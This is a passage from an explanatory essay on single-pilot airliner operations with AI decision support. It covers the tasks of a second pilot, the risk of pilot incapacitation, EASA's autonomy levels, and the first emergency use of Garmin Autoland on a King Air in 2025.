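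George's 80% figure is a reason to give pilots better tools, but it doesn't show that an aircraft would be safer with one pilot. The figure includes only errors that ended in accidents, not those a second pilot caught. The pilot shortage supports smaller crews more on economic grounds than on safety grounds. It would be a safety argument if the only alternative were tired or poorly trained crews, but airlines could also train more pilots or fly less.

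Whether one pilot with an AI adviser is safe enough depends on what the arrangement is compared with. EASA wants AI to add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. One pilot with an excellent adviser might be as safe as two pilots are today without one. But two pilots with the same adviser might be safer still, in which case removing one would give up that extra safety to cut costs. Passengers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that trade is acceptable.

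Aviation professionals have mixed feelings about AI in general. In an EASA survey, they gave eight hypothetical uses an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one of them, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*. The scores measure acceptance, which may change with experience, and can't show how safe a smaller crew would be.

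Some industry figures rule out flights with no pilots at all, which is a separate question from whether one pilot could fly alone. Manish Uppal, who heads flight operations at Air India, ruled out pilotless flights at a 2026 conference, according to The New Indian Express' *AI can boost training quality, but can’t ensure pilot-less aircraft, say experts* (2026).

### What the second pilot does that advice could replace

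An adviser could take over some of the second pilot's work almost entirely and some of it not at all.

| Second pilot's task | What advice could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Running checklists | Find the procedure and track the steps | Moving switches while the other pilot flies |
| Looking up information | Collect weather, runway and fuel figures | Noticing that a figure is out of date or implausible |
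| Cross-checking actions | Warn that a lever doesn't match the failed engine | Mistakes that the sensors don't show |
| Questioning a decision | Point out a limit the plan would exceed | Facts missing from the data |
| Inspecting damage in the cabin | Suggest where to look | Going there |
| Taking over from a pilot who collapses | Nothing | All of it |

The first two tasks take up much of a crew's time in an emergency, so an adviser could greatly reduce the workload of a pilot flying alone. The pilot would still have to read the advice, carry it out and fly the aircraft, jobs that two pilots can divide. The average workload could look acceptable even if there were a few minutes when one person couldn't do everything.

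Cross-checking is harder to assess. Two-person crews in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues were no better than individuals at catching the automation's errors, and the TransAsia captain shut down the wrong engine although his colleague had asked him to wait. A second pilot therefore doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. But successful cross-checks rarely lead to an accident report, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often cross-checking works.

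Software can cross-check some actions more consistently than a tired person. But it can't independently check its own advice, and if it reads the same faulty sensor as the pilot's display, a match between the two is little evidence that the reading is correct. If software replaced the second pilot, it could introduce bad advice, and there would be one fewer person who might notice it.

Pilot incapacitation is the firmest limit on decision support, because somebody has to act on the advice. If each pilot became unable to fly on a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 flights, an airline making 1 million single-pilot flights a year would have about 10 with nobody able to fly. With two pilots, both would be incapacitated on 1 in 10 billion flights if their illnesses were independent. The two-pilot risk would be higher than that, because fumes or a loss of cabin pressure can affect both pilots at once, but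 it would still be far lower than the risk with one pilot.

A single-pilot airliner would need a system that could take control if the pilot collapsed, as the DARWIN prototype did when a test pilot acted out a collapse. EASA gives a virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew as an example of Level 2B, but at that level the person must be able to intervene in every decision or action, which a collapsed pilot can't do. If the system then had to land the aircraft unaided, it would be operating at Level 3, where EASA's guidance is newest and accountability is unsettled. On extended minimum-crew flights, the resting pilot could return to the cockpit, but someone or something would have to wake that pilot, who would then need time to understand the situation.

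### Autoland over Colorado

Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft and small turboprops, already takes control of the aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio and lands. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984 and had been fitted with Autoland only that February, according to King Air Magazine.

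The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, at about 13:43 on a repositioning flight. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that it then lost cabin pressure rapidly and without any command from the crew. This is dangerous at high altitude partly because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, including a pilot's judgement of whether he is impaired. According to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the operator's chief executive told CBS that Autoland activated by itself after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels.

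According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. They had reported the pressurisation problem to air traffic control, but ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it without injuries. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that a crew flew it on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for pilots to manage without a pressurised cabin.

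The crew let Autoland handle the rest of the flight, from the route to the touchdown. The aircraft kept flying towards a runway even if the pilots did nothing, whereas a system that only gives advice relies on them to carry it out. That makes Autoland much safer when pilots may be losing consciousness.

Two conscious pilots were watching during the King Air flight and could choose whether to leave Autoland on, so the flight did not test the system with a lone pilot who had collapsed. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, so confidence in Autoland has to come from its certification tests. The King Air's known fault was in its pressurisation. An airliner with Qantas flight 32's damage would be much harder to land, because the software would need information about how the damaged aircraft handled before it could choose a safe approach.

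Unlike a system that only advises, one that can take control automatically needs a way to determine when to do so. Taking over too late may leave an incapacitated pilot without help, while taking over too soon may remove control from a pilot who is silent because he is busy with the emergency. Garmin's system used cabin altitude as a clear trigger and let the pilots keep or cancel its help. There is no such clear trigger when a pilot is conscious but confused, or is confidently flying towards the wrong airport.
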